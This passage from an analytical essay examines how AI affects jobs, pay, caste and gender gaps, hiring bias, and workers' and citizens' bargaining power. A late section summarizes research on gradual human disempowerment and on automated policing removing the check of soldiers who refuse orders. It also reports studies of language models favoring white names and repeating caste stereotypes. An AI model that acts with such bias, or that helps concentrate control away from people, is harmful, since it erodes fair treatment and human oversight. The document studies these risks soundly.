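| Customer service representatives | May 2024 – May 2025 | −4.8% | +0.8% (all workers) |
| Secretaries, except medical, legal and executive | May 2024 – May 2025 | −1.8% | +0.8% (all workers) |

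Employment in the 18 occupations together fell by only 0.2 percent, because the health care boom created many jobs for medical secretaries. Excluding medical secretaries, it fell by 1.6 percent.

Davis reports in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* that average weekly pay in the industries most exposed to AI rose by 8.5 percent, compared with 7.5 percent nationally, even though those industries lost jobs. Part of the increase may come from losing lower-paid workers. An office with six senior employees at $2,000 a week and four juniors at $1,000 pays $1,600 on average. If two juniors leave and the company does not replace them, the average rises to $1,750 without anyone getting a raise.

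Davis also compared 205 occupations by the pay gap between experienced workers and beginners. Where experience adds a lot to pay, as in law, greater exposure to AI went with slightly faster wage growth. Where it adds little, as for ticket agents, greater exposure went with slightly slower growth. This pattern disadvantages groups that have been excluded from jobs with long career ladders.

AI can also help less skilled workers catch up. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15 percent, with the largest gains among new and less skilled agents. But if a beginner with the assistant is nearly as good as a veteran, the company has less reason to pay for experience.

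How workers fare after losing their jobs depends on their outside options. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre et al., 2026) scored workers' capacity to adapt in each occupation, based on their savings, age, location and transferable skills. Of 37.1 million highly exposed Americans, 26.5 million worked in occupations that scored above the median. Another 6.1 million, 86 percent of them women, were in the lowest-scoring quarter of occupations, mostly as office clerks, secretaries and receptionists. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026), a version of the study that covers fewer occupations, estimates the last group at 3.3 million, so its size depends heavily on method.

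The concentration of women in vulnerable jobs is less doubtful. *More Than 30 Percent of Workers in the Most AI-Vulnerable Jobs* (2026), a report by the advocacy group National Partnership for Women & Families, finds that women hold 83 percent of the jobs in the 15 most vulnerable occupations. Black women's share of these jobs is more than one and a half times their share of the workforce.

These scores may be too optimistic even for lawyers and programmers, because they rely on research about local layoffs, after which other employers still wanted the same skills. Other employers would not want those skills if most offices cut the same jobs at once, as cotton planters did.

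### Indian graduates and call centers

In India, Dalits are less exposed to AI largely because they are shut out of the exposed jobs. In *The Privilege of Exposure*, Mishra (2026) matched three measures of exposure to the occupations of 82,830 employed graduates in a 2025 national survey. About 25 percent of Scheduled Caste (Dalit) graduates and 32 percent of Scheduled Tribe graduates did farm work or elementary jobs such as construction labor, compared with 12 percent of graduates in a mostly upper-caste group. In that group, 5.3 percent were software developers, compared with 2.1 percent of Scheduled Caste graduates. The caste gap in exposure was largest among graduates under 31 and about twice as wide in private jobs as in government jobs, where quotas apply.

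Mishra expects AI to widen the caste gap in earnings, because graduates in more exposed occupations earn more. An occupation one standard deviation higher in exposure pays about 22 percent more, although the most easily automated clerical jobs don't share this advantage. But this premium in current pay doesn't show how AI has affected earnings. If AI later replaces software developers, the caste gap could narrow because upper-caste graduates lose income, without any gain for Dalit graduates doing manual work such as carrying bricks.

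The software industry was becoming less open to Dalits before AI could have had much effect. *The social gaps in India's IT workforce* (Baruah and Wankhar, 2025) reports that employment in information technology grew 1.89 times between 2017–18 and 2023–24, while the Scheduled Caste share fell from 9.93 to 7.12 percent. On these shares, only about 4 percent of the added jobs went to the Scheduled Castes, who make up almost 20 percent of all workers, while about 54 percent went to the more privileged castes. Shares from a general household survey are imprecise for one industry, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

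Hiring in India's call centers and other outsourced office work has slowed sharply. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the industry employed about 1.65 million people and had added fewer than 17,000 in each of the previous two years, compared with 130,000 in 2022–23. It mostly hired people who spoke good English, which favored families with money for schooling. In Indian information technology, however, ICRIER's company-funded survey *AI and Jobs* found higher demand for the occupations more exposed to AI.

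### Could AI overturn the old rankings?

Some writers expect AI to reverse social hierarchies because it can draft a contract more easily than it can repair a wall. In *How AI will invert varna hierarchy, rewarding hands-on skill over birth-based entitlement*, Sidhu, a retired senior official from Punjab, applies this idea to the ancient Hindu ranking of priests and scholars, warriors, merchants and laborers. Sidhu reasons that software makes learned advice cheap and takes away merchants' advantage of knowing prices that others do not. Plumbers, welders and builders would become relatively scarce and could bargain for more. Sidhu calls the argument a hypothesis and expects caste to survive in marriage and prejudice.

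American pay data give limited support to the idea that AI has strengthened skilled trades relative to office work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), elevator installers and repairers averaged $109,820 a year in May 2025, while customer service representatives averaged $46,590. But construction workers as a whole averaged $65,360, less than the national average of $69,770, and plumbers' helpers averaged $43,730. General managers averaged $134,940, more than any of these trades. A few skilled trades already paid more than much office work, and these figures don't show that AI raised their pay.

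Manual workers may soon face more competition from robots. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, describe machines that combine sight and touch to handle objects in cluttered spaces. The humanoid robot Atlas can recover an object it has dropped without separate training for each task. Sidhu replies that software is cheap to copy, while robots are expensive and break down on messy building sites, so the change could take decades. That is plausible for repairs in old buildings, but less so for warehouses, where floors are flat and the work is repetitive.

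Displaced office workers could also crowd into manual jobs. Suppose a town has 1,000 manual workers who earn $200 a day. AI makes the town richer, and the added demand for building work raises their pay to $220. If each 1 percent increase in the number of manual workers lowers pay by half a percent, 100 newcomers would bring it down to $209 and 300 would bring it down to $187. Once more than about 180 people join them, the original workers earn less than the $200 they started with. The newcomers would also have less to spend on builders than before.

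Many American clerks would probably look for care work before masonry. If a tenth of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers became home health and personal care aides, the number of aides would rise by 14 percent, and the occupation already pays less than average. Manual labor is even less scarce in India, where 55 percent of all workers are in farm or elementary occupations, according to Mishra's survey.

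Even where manual skill becomes scarce, the people who traditionally did the work may not get the higher pay. Upper-caste landowners who would not touch a plough were willing to drive a tractor, and Bombay's weavers kept Dalits away from the best-paid looms. If plumbing or welding starts to pay as well as engineering, higher-ranked families may send their sons into it and use their money to buy the tools and win the contracts. Counterview's *Caste 'continues to influence' hiring, wages, migration patterns in India* (2026) reports on an academic study that found discrimination in both formal and informal work.

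### Supervision by software

Employers also use AI to control the workers they keep. Software can monitor all of them, so employers who use it have less need to win loyalty the way cotton planters did, with protection and favors.

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign work, monitor it or judge the people who do it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed managers at more than 6,000 companies and reported in 2025 that 90 percent of American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79 percent in four European countries and 40 percent in Japan. Many of these tools are simple programs rather than AI.

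In Amazon's French warehouses, scanners recorded pauses of ten minutes or more and flagged workers who scanned an item within 1.25 seconds of the last one. France's data protection agency judged this excessive and fined the company 32 million euros in December 2023. A US Senate committee's majority staff calculated that Amazon's American warehouses had over 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and blamed the pace of work. Amazon disputed this. The comparison can't separate the effects of monitoring from those of robots, quotas and the kinds of goods in each warehouse.

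Software can also change how much of each sale a worker keeps. Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford analyzed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers. After Uber began setting each fare and driver's payment by algorithm in 2023, the company's typical share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 percent. The drivers volunteered their records, so they may not be typical, but comparing the same drivers before and after the change reduces that problem. A driver who sees only one offer at a time can refuse a trip, but cannot easily tell whether other drivers are getting better terms.

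### Bias in hiring

Hiring software can exclude members of a group before any manager meets them. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan put different names on the same résumés and had three language models rank them against job descriptions. The models favored names common among white people in 85 percent of the tests, and résumés with Black men's names fared worst.

Jiafu An and colleagues found a smaller effect when they had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés. Black men scored lower than otherwise similar white men, a gap equivalent by their estimate to 1 to 3 percentage points in the chance of being hired. Women scored higher than men. Small biases matter more when thousands of employers use the same few models, because an applicant marked down at one company may be marked down at the others too.

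Managers do not reliably correct for bias in hiring software. In a 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues, 528 people chose job candidates with advice from a simulated AI. When the AI was severely biased, they followed its racial preferences up to 90 percent of the time.

Models also repeat caste stereotypes. In 2025, *MIT Technology Review* gave OpenAI's GPT-5 sentences to complete, and the model chose the stereotyped answer in 76 percent of them. For example, it made the sewage cleaner a Dalit. The test measured associations, not hiring decisions, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5. But a recruiter can often guess caste from an Indian surname, and a language model may be able to do the same from what it learned in training.

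Software can also reduce discrimination. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to interviews with an AI or a human recruiter. Human recruiters made the final decisions in both cases. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 percent more job offers, and reports of sex discrimination fell by almost half.

### The people who label data

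AI developers depend on people who sort images, rate answers and mark harmful text so that models can learn from their judgments. Much of this work goes to poor countries. In 2021 OpenAI hired the outsourcing company Sama to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. According to *Time*, OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2.

Data labeling can be a bottleneck in AI development, but labelers gained little power from this because companies could send the work elsewhere. In 2023, more than 150 people who had moderated or labeled content for large technology companies voted in Nairobi to form a union. The next year, the labeling platform Remotasks abruptly closed to workers in Kenya.

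India's software trade association estimated that about 70,000 Indians worked in data labeling in 2021. The work can bring cash to villages where Dalits would otherwise depend on landowners. Karya, a nonprofit that recruits rural people from low castes and tribal groups, pays about $5 an hour, nearly 20 times India's minimum wage. Karya's unusual pay shows that low wages are partly a choice by intermediary companies.

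Professionals who train AI models earn much more than other workers doing similar work. Mercor, an American company that hires lawyers, doctors and other experts for this work, reported in 2025 that it paid more than $85 an hour on average. The systems these experts help train may later compete with them.

### What strikes and contracts have won

Hollywood unions have won some of the best-known limits on AI. The 11,500 film and television writers of the Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023. Under their new contract, studios may not credit AI as a writer or require writers to use it, and they must tell writers when material comes from AI. Actors won the right to consent to digital copies of themselves and to be paid for them.

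Video game performers struck from July 2024 until the following summer. Their contract lets them suspend consent during a strike for companies to make new material with their digital copies. Without that rule, a company could replace striking performers with their digital copies, and a strike would put much less pressure on the company.

Some lower-paid workers have also won protection. In 2023 the Culinary Workers Union in Las Vegas, whose members include cooks and hotel housekeepers, reached agreements with the big casino companies just before a planned strike. Under these agreements, a worker who loses a job to technology gets $2,000 for each year of service. This makes replacing workers more expensive but doesn't prevent companies from doing it. Someone with ten years of service would get $20,000, less than a year's wages.

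These workers could bargain because they already had unions, and because an empty hotel or a delayed film quickly costs an employer money. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, proposes laws that would make employers disclose their use of AI and consult workers about it. For people without a union at work, it suggests a shared fund that they could spend on training, legal help or union membership. Graduates who cannot get a first job could not use the disclosure and consultation rights, because they have no employer.

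## Political power when labor is not needed

The screenwriters and casino workers who won limits on AI could bargain because their employers still needed them. Rulers and the rich have also shared money and power because they needed people as soldiers, skilled workers or taxpayers, or because they feared revolt. If AI and robots did most work, including fighting and policing, all these motives would weaken, though not equally.

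### The threat of revolt

In 1832, 1867 and 1884, Britain's elite extended the vote to people who were likely to use it to tax the elite. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, attribute this to fear of revolution. Handing out money in a crisis would have cost the elite less, but the poor would have expected the payments to stop once the crisis passed. The vote let the poor set taxes in later years too.

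A worked example shows when payments are not enough to prevent a revolt. In a country with an average income of $100, four-fifths of the people earn $50 a year and the rest earn $300. Taxes cannot go above 40 percent, because the rich would then move their wealth into activities that the state can't tax. A 40 percent tax, shared equally among everyone, leaves each poor person with $70. A revolt would destroy half of the country's wealth, and the poor would divide the rest, getting $62.50 each. They would therefore revolt rather than accept $50, but not if they could count on $70.

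Suppose that revolt is possible each year with probability q, and that an elite that keeps power pays the poor only in years when revolt is possible. If people value next year's dollar at 90 cents, this arrangement is worth 70 − 0.9 × 20 × (1 − q) dollars a year to a poor person, who gets $20 less in each year without payments.

| Chance of a revolt threat in any year | Value of payments made only under threat | What the elite must do to prevent a revolt |
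|---|---|---|
| 20% | $55.60 | Extend the vote |
| 58% | about $62.50 | Break-even point |
| 80% | $66.40 | Pay when threatened |

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites who face a constant threat of revolution can placate the poor with money alone, because the payments seldom stop. When the threat is rare, the poor cannot count on future payments, so elites have to give them the vote. They use this result to explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced a welfare state while its parliament remained too weak to appoint ministers.

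Labor-replacing AI would change the example in two opposite ways. If surveillance and automated police meant that a revolt destroyed 60 percent of the country's wealth, each poor person would get $50 from it, the same as they would have without any concession, so the elite would not need to concede anything. But people who lose their work have less to lose from revolt. If their earnings fell to $10 and the country's total income stayed the same, the revolt would still give them $50. Even the vote would no longer satisfy them, because a 40 percent tax would raise their income to only $46. The elite could then safely refuse concessions only if a revolt would destroy at least 92 percent of the wealth.

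The model assumes that every revolt succeeds, but an elite with enough force to reliably defeat revolts would face no such threat. It also assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848 and took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and Southern U.S. states later took it from most Black men. The poor in the model are a majority, whereas a small subordinate group can seldom threaten revolution on its own.

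Some groups gained rights without such a threat. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the enfranchisement of British women mostly to changing attitudes, because the suffragettes' protests and bombings never put the state at risk. AI would not necessarily weaken that source of rights.

### Soldiers and skilled workers

Governments that needed millions of soldiers had another reason to make concessions. In *The Conscription of Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argue that mass warfare contributed much to policies that scholars have credited to elections, above all high taxes on the rich. In countries that mobilized for the First World War, the average top income tax rate rose from 4 percent in 1913 to 63 percent in 1920, compared with a rise from 10 to 17 percent elsewhere, according to *Taxation as Compensation*, Hemel's review of their later book.

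Scheve and Stasavage also found that top tax rates did not rise significantly in the ten years after a country gave all men the vote. This is a problem for Acemoglu and Robinson, who expect new voters to tax the rich. Total taxes in Britain did rise from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, but the First World War accounts for some of that increase.

Scheve and Stasavage think the war changed beliefs about fairness. Many people felt that if the state conscripted young men, it should also conscript wealth. Arguments that taxes should make up for unequal sacrifices or advantages grew from less than 6 percent to 62 percent of claims about fair taxation in the British Parliament. Hemel suspects that bargaining power mattered more, because the rich could supply money but not enough young men. Dorr and Shin's *War, inequality, and taxation* (2020) found that mass war raised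 taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the resources to prevent it, which suggests that arguments about fairness were not enough.

Even before AI, machines had weakened the political power that ordinary people have when governments need them as soldiers. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), a study of 13 great powers since 1600, finds that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century and that precise long-range weapons made them less desirable in the late twentieth. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Scheve predicts that drones and professional soldiers will fight most future wars and that the top tax rates of the postwar decades will not return. But Russia and Ukraine have each mobilized hundreds of thousands of people since 2022, so governments can still need many soldiers even when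 both sides use drones.

Employers once had a similar need for educated workers. In 1841 only about 5 percent of male workers in England had jobs that strictly required reading, and the state spent almost nothing on schools. By the 1860s manufacturers faced foreign competition and wanted workers who could follow drawings and written instructions, but each owner hesitated to pay for schools alone because rivals could hire the graduates. Galor and Moav (2006), in *Das Human-Kapital*, argue that factory owners therefore backed public schooling for their own profit, and that it then raised wages and blurred the line between workers and capitalists.

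In 1902, British members of Parliament were more likely to support public secondary schools if industry in their counties used more skilled labor. This fits the theory that employers support public schooling when they need educated workers, though parents in such counties may also have pressed for schools. Large landowners had less use for educated workers. In *Inequality in Land Ownership, the Emergence of Human Capital Promoting Institutions*, Galor, Moav and Vollrath (2008) find that concentrated land ownership held down school spending in the early twentieth-century United States.

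AI is the most direct threat to owners' motive to pay for other people's schooling, because an owner whose software did the skilled work would have as little reason to do so as a cotton planter had. Schools could still survive for other purposes, since European governments ran them to promote religion, social order and military efficiency long before factory owners needed workers who could read.

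### The intelligence curse and the oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) predict that if employers and governments needed people for very little, companies would first stop hiring beginners and then replace employees from the bottom of the organization upward. Governments would collect more revenue from AI companies and less from workers, so they would gain less from the schools and public services that make ordinary people productive. People without earnings would then have little power to demand these services.

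Drago and Laine compare this future to a rentier state, which depends mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its government revenue from oil. Corporate taxes, which would include taxes on AI companies, averaged only 11.5 percent of revenue in rich countries in 2022. A rapid rise in that share would be a warning sign. The United States is still far from depending on AI profits. Individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84 percent of federal revenue in fiscal year 2024, though some of the income tax falls on investors and business owners.

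Some oil states have treated their people much better than others. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each took in a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute such differences to how much the ruler feared revolt. Oman's sultan fought an armed rebellion in the province of Dhofar until the mid-1970s. Drago and Laine reply that AI would make rebellions easier to detect, and that a ruler who spends money on the people out of fear can stop when he is no longer afraid.

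Norway is a more hopeful case. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per resident. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and research that Drago and Laine cite suggests that other fairly democratic countries also escaped the political harm. Many rich countries could start the AI era with the same advantages. But Norway still gets about 70 percent of its government revenue from other sources, and oil did not replace its workers, who belong to strong unions. Its experience shows that a democracy can share a windfall, but it doesn't show whether one could do so after most citizens had lost their economic role.

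In some Gulf states, most residents have no claim on the oil money. Citizens get free schooling, health care and often government jobs, but they make up only about a tenth of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Migrants do most of the work and can't vote or normally become citizens. Their right to stay depends on an employer's sponsorship, and in Qatar they needed the employer's permission to change jobs until a reform in 2020. Gulf rulers need the migrants' labor more than that of most citizens, yet citizens live far better because citizenship entitles them to benefits and rulers care about their loyalty.

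Citizenship can also be insecure. Kuwait's emir suspended parliament in May 2024, and the government has since taken citizenship from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it through marriage.

Government spending on retired people is evidence against the claim that governments invest only in people who produce something for them. Social Security and Medicare, the American pension and health programs for older people, take up about a third of the federal budget. Most of the recipients no longer work, but they vote in large numbers. Their benefits may also depend on younger voters, who support pensions partly because they expect to collect one. People who had never worked, and whose situation other voters never expected to share, might get less sympathy.

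### Gradual disempowerment

Drago and Laine worry mostly about the people and organizations that would control AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even those people could lose control, even if no AI system plots to take it. People influence governments and companies deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Governments and companies also have to serve people to some extent because they can't operate without human clerks, soldiers, customers and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues think most people underestimate how much this dependence matters because no society has ever been without it.

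Competition would push organizations to replace human decision-makers with AI. A company that kept slow human managers would lose customers to one that did not, and a state that kept human officers would fear rivals with faster machines. As people lost influence in one area, they would find it harder to defend their influence in others. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could use their profits to lobby against laws that protect workers. People might still live comfortably and vote but have little effect on what happened. In the worst case, they might be unable to afford food, or land that AI systems could use more profitably.

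The argument is convincing about force. In Petrograd in early 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on crowds joined the crowds instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. Machines would not do that, but human soldiers protect people this way only when enough of them refuse. In 1989 a Chinese general refused to lead his army against protesters in Beijing, and the country's leaders replaced him and sent the troops in anyway.

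Kulveit and colleagues' claim that being needed leads to political rights fits American history less well. Black Southerners lost the vote while planters depended on their work and regained it while machines were replacing their labor. Being needed is one of several sources of political power, and it helps only people who can safely withhold what others need.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual disempowerment scenarios assume that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. A long halt would leave people with whatever influence they still had. But replacing human police and soldiers does not require endless progress, because machines can watch a crowd without being as capable as the best scientists.

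*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the gains to those who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that redistribution would make people depend on the state at the same time as the state stopped depending on them. Today a government that mistreats its taxpayers risks losing revenue, but one that paid most people's incomes out of taxes on AI would not face that risk and could threaten to stop the payments.

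### What might outlast the need for workers

Owners of AI companies would still depend on the state. A share in a company is a legal claim that has value only while courts and police enforce it. Governments can also find and tax data centers, which are too large to hide. Voters therefore have some power over owners as long as they control the government. The state's power over owners does not protect people whom the government ignores. South African courts, for example, enforced white farmers' property rights while the state removed Black tenants from the same farms.

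Concessions can last long after the need for them has ended. High top income tax rates in the United States, a concession from the era of mass armies, lasted for decades. The top rate stayed above 90 percent for more than a decade after the Korean War and was still 70 percent during the Vietnam War. Hemel points out that no simple theory of wartime sacrifice explains this. Congress then cut the rate sharply in the 1980s. Established rights may give people time to find new sources of power, but perhaps no more than a generation or two.

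For now, voters can still punish and reward politicians over AI. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in that month's congressional elections, while groups favoring stricter safety rules did well. It also judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. These elections are good evidence that money from AI companies does not yet control Congress. They are weaker evidence about a future in which most voters have no wages to spend on campaigns or give up in a strike.

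In *AI's Economic Peril*, Bell and Korinek (2023) warn that inequality and weak democracy could reinforce each other. If AI moved income from workers to owners, the owners could buy more influence, and a government under their influence would do less to reduce inequality. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) adds that the cost of training and running AI has already concentrated capital and given technology companies more reason to seek control over their regulators.

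Britain's history suggests that the opposite can also happen. On the Gini index, where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person gets all the income, inequality in England and Wales rose from 0.40 in 1823 to 0.63 in 1871. Parliament extended the vote during those decades, and by 1901 the index had fallen to 0.44. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that inequality caused unrest, which helped bring about democracy. Bell and Korinek's loop is therefore not inevitable, but it becomes more likely if governments can suppress unrest easily or if angry people have no way to organize.

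### Keeping bargaining power without being needed for work

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment. They consider most limits on AI's role to be stopgaps, because countries that adopted them could fall behind those that did not. Several proposals would still preserve some bargaining power, but they differ in who could take it away.

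| Proposal | Measures of hierarchy it mainly protects | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared ownership of AI capital | Pay, freedom to leave | A government that seizes, taxes or spends the assets; individual owners who sell |
| Cash transfers | Pay, freedom to leave | A legislature, or officials who decide who qualifies |
| Stronger unions | Pay, political voice, social standing | Employers who automate members' work; legislatures that restrict unions |
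| Limits on automated force | Exposure to force, political voice | Leaders who command the police and army |

The state could hold shares in AI companies on everyone's behalf, or give each person some. Preventing poverty this way would take far less public ownership than preserving ordinary people's economic influence. Suppose an economy produces $100 and pays workers $53, and AI then doubles output to $200 but cuts workers' pay to $20. If the public owned about 18 percent of the capital, it would receive about $33, enough to bring workers' income back to $53. To keep their income at 53 percent of the larger economy, or $106, the public would have to own almost half of the capital.

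Alaska has put part of its oil income into a public fund since the 1970s, and the fund pays every eligible resident a yearly dividend. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's payment, and the state supreme court upheld the cut. Private shares are harder for a government to take back, but poor people may have to sell them. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many sold them for a little cash to buyers who gained control of the companies.

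People would have more influence if they could also vote their shares. But minority shareholders rarely decide what a company does, and a fund whose managers answered to the government would mainly add to the government's power.

**Cash transfers.** A regular payment that does not depend on having a job would improve everyone's outside option. A worker could refuse a bad employer, and a woman could leave a husband or village she depended on for food. But whoever controls the payment could withhold it, as Leflore County did when it cut off surplus food. A national payment to everyone, with no local official deciding who deserved it, would be harder to withhold.

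Even national payments with broad support can depend on a person's political record. In 1956 the United States deported Ephram Nestor, an immigrant who had once belonged to the Communist Party, and stopped the pension he had paid taxes toward for 19 years. The Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that those taxes had given him no property right to the pension.

Money also may not replace the standing that people get from work. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would refuse even 120 percent of their salary. That share was nearly the same among people with low and high incomes. About a quarter of workers valued their jobs mainly for pay and benefits, while others cared most about purpose, companionship or recognition.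 Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary but would not make up for everything people lose with their jobs. The choice was hypothetical, so the survey can't show how people would feel after years without work, particularly if most of their neighbors had none either.

Union power still depends mainly on members' ability to stop work, so AI that can do that work would eventually weaken it. In *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek (2024) recommend promoting unions and giving workers a say in how employers introduce technology, especially in office jobs. While employers still need their members, unions could trade some of their power for rights that outlast it. In Germany, workers' representatives hold half of the supervisory board seats at companies with more than 2,000 employees, though the shareholders' side can break a tie. Workers would keep these seats if machines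 took over some of their work, but a company that dismissed most of its German staff could fall below the legal threshold.

Union agreements protect members first, and organized workers can shut others out, as Bombay's weavers shut out Dalits. A union could help a subordinate group only if it admitted that group to the jobs it protected.

**Limits on automated force.** Laws could require human officers to approve arrests and the use of weapons, restrict mass surveillance, and make commanders personally responsible for what their machines do. In the example of revolt, these rules would keep the poor's threat credible, so the elite would still have a reason to make concessions.

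Requiring a human to approve each decision would not be enough. A ruler who needs 10,000 officers to control a city has to rely on many who have friends and relatives in the crowd. If software lets one officer direct a hundred machines, the ruler needs only 100 officers and can choose the most loyal. A useful limit would therefore also set a minimum number of people who must take part and let courts and legislators inspect the system. The leaders bound by the law would still have the best opportunity to break it in secret or suspend it in an emergency, and they could use fear of foreign rivals as an excuse.

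Such limits can also hurt a group that needs the state's protection. In 1878 Congress restricted the use of the army to enforce domestic law, largely because Southern Democrats objected to the federal troops who had protected Black voters at polling places. An exception for enforcing federal law allowed President Dwight Eisenhower to send soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957, when a mob and the state's governor tried to keep nine Black students out of a high school.
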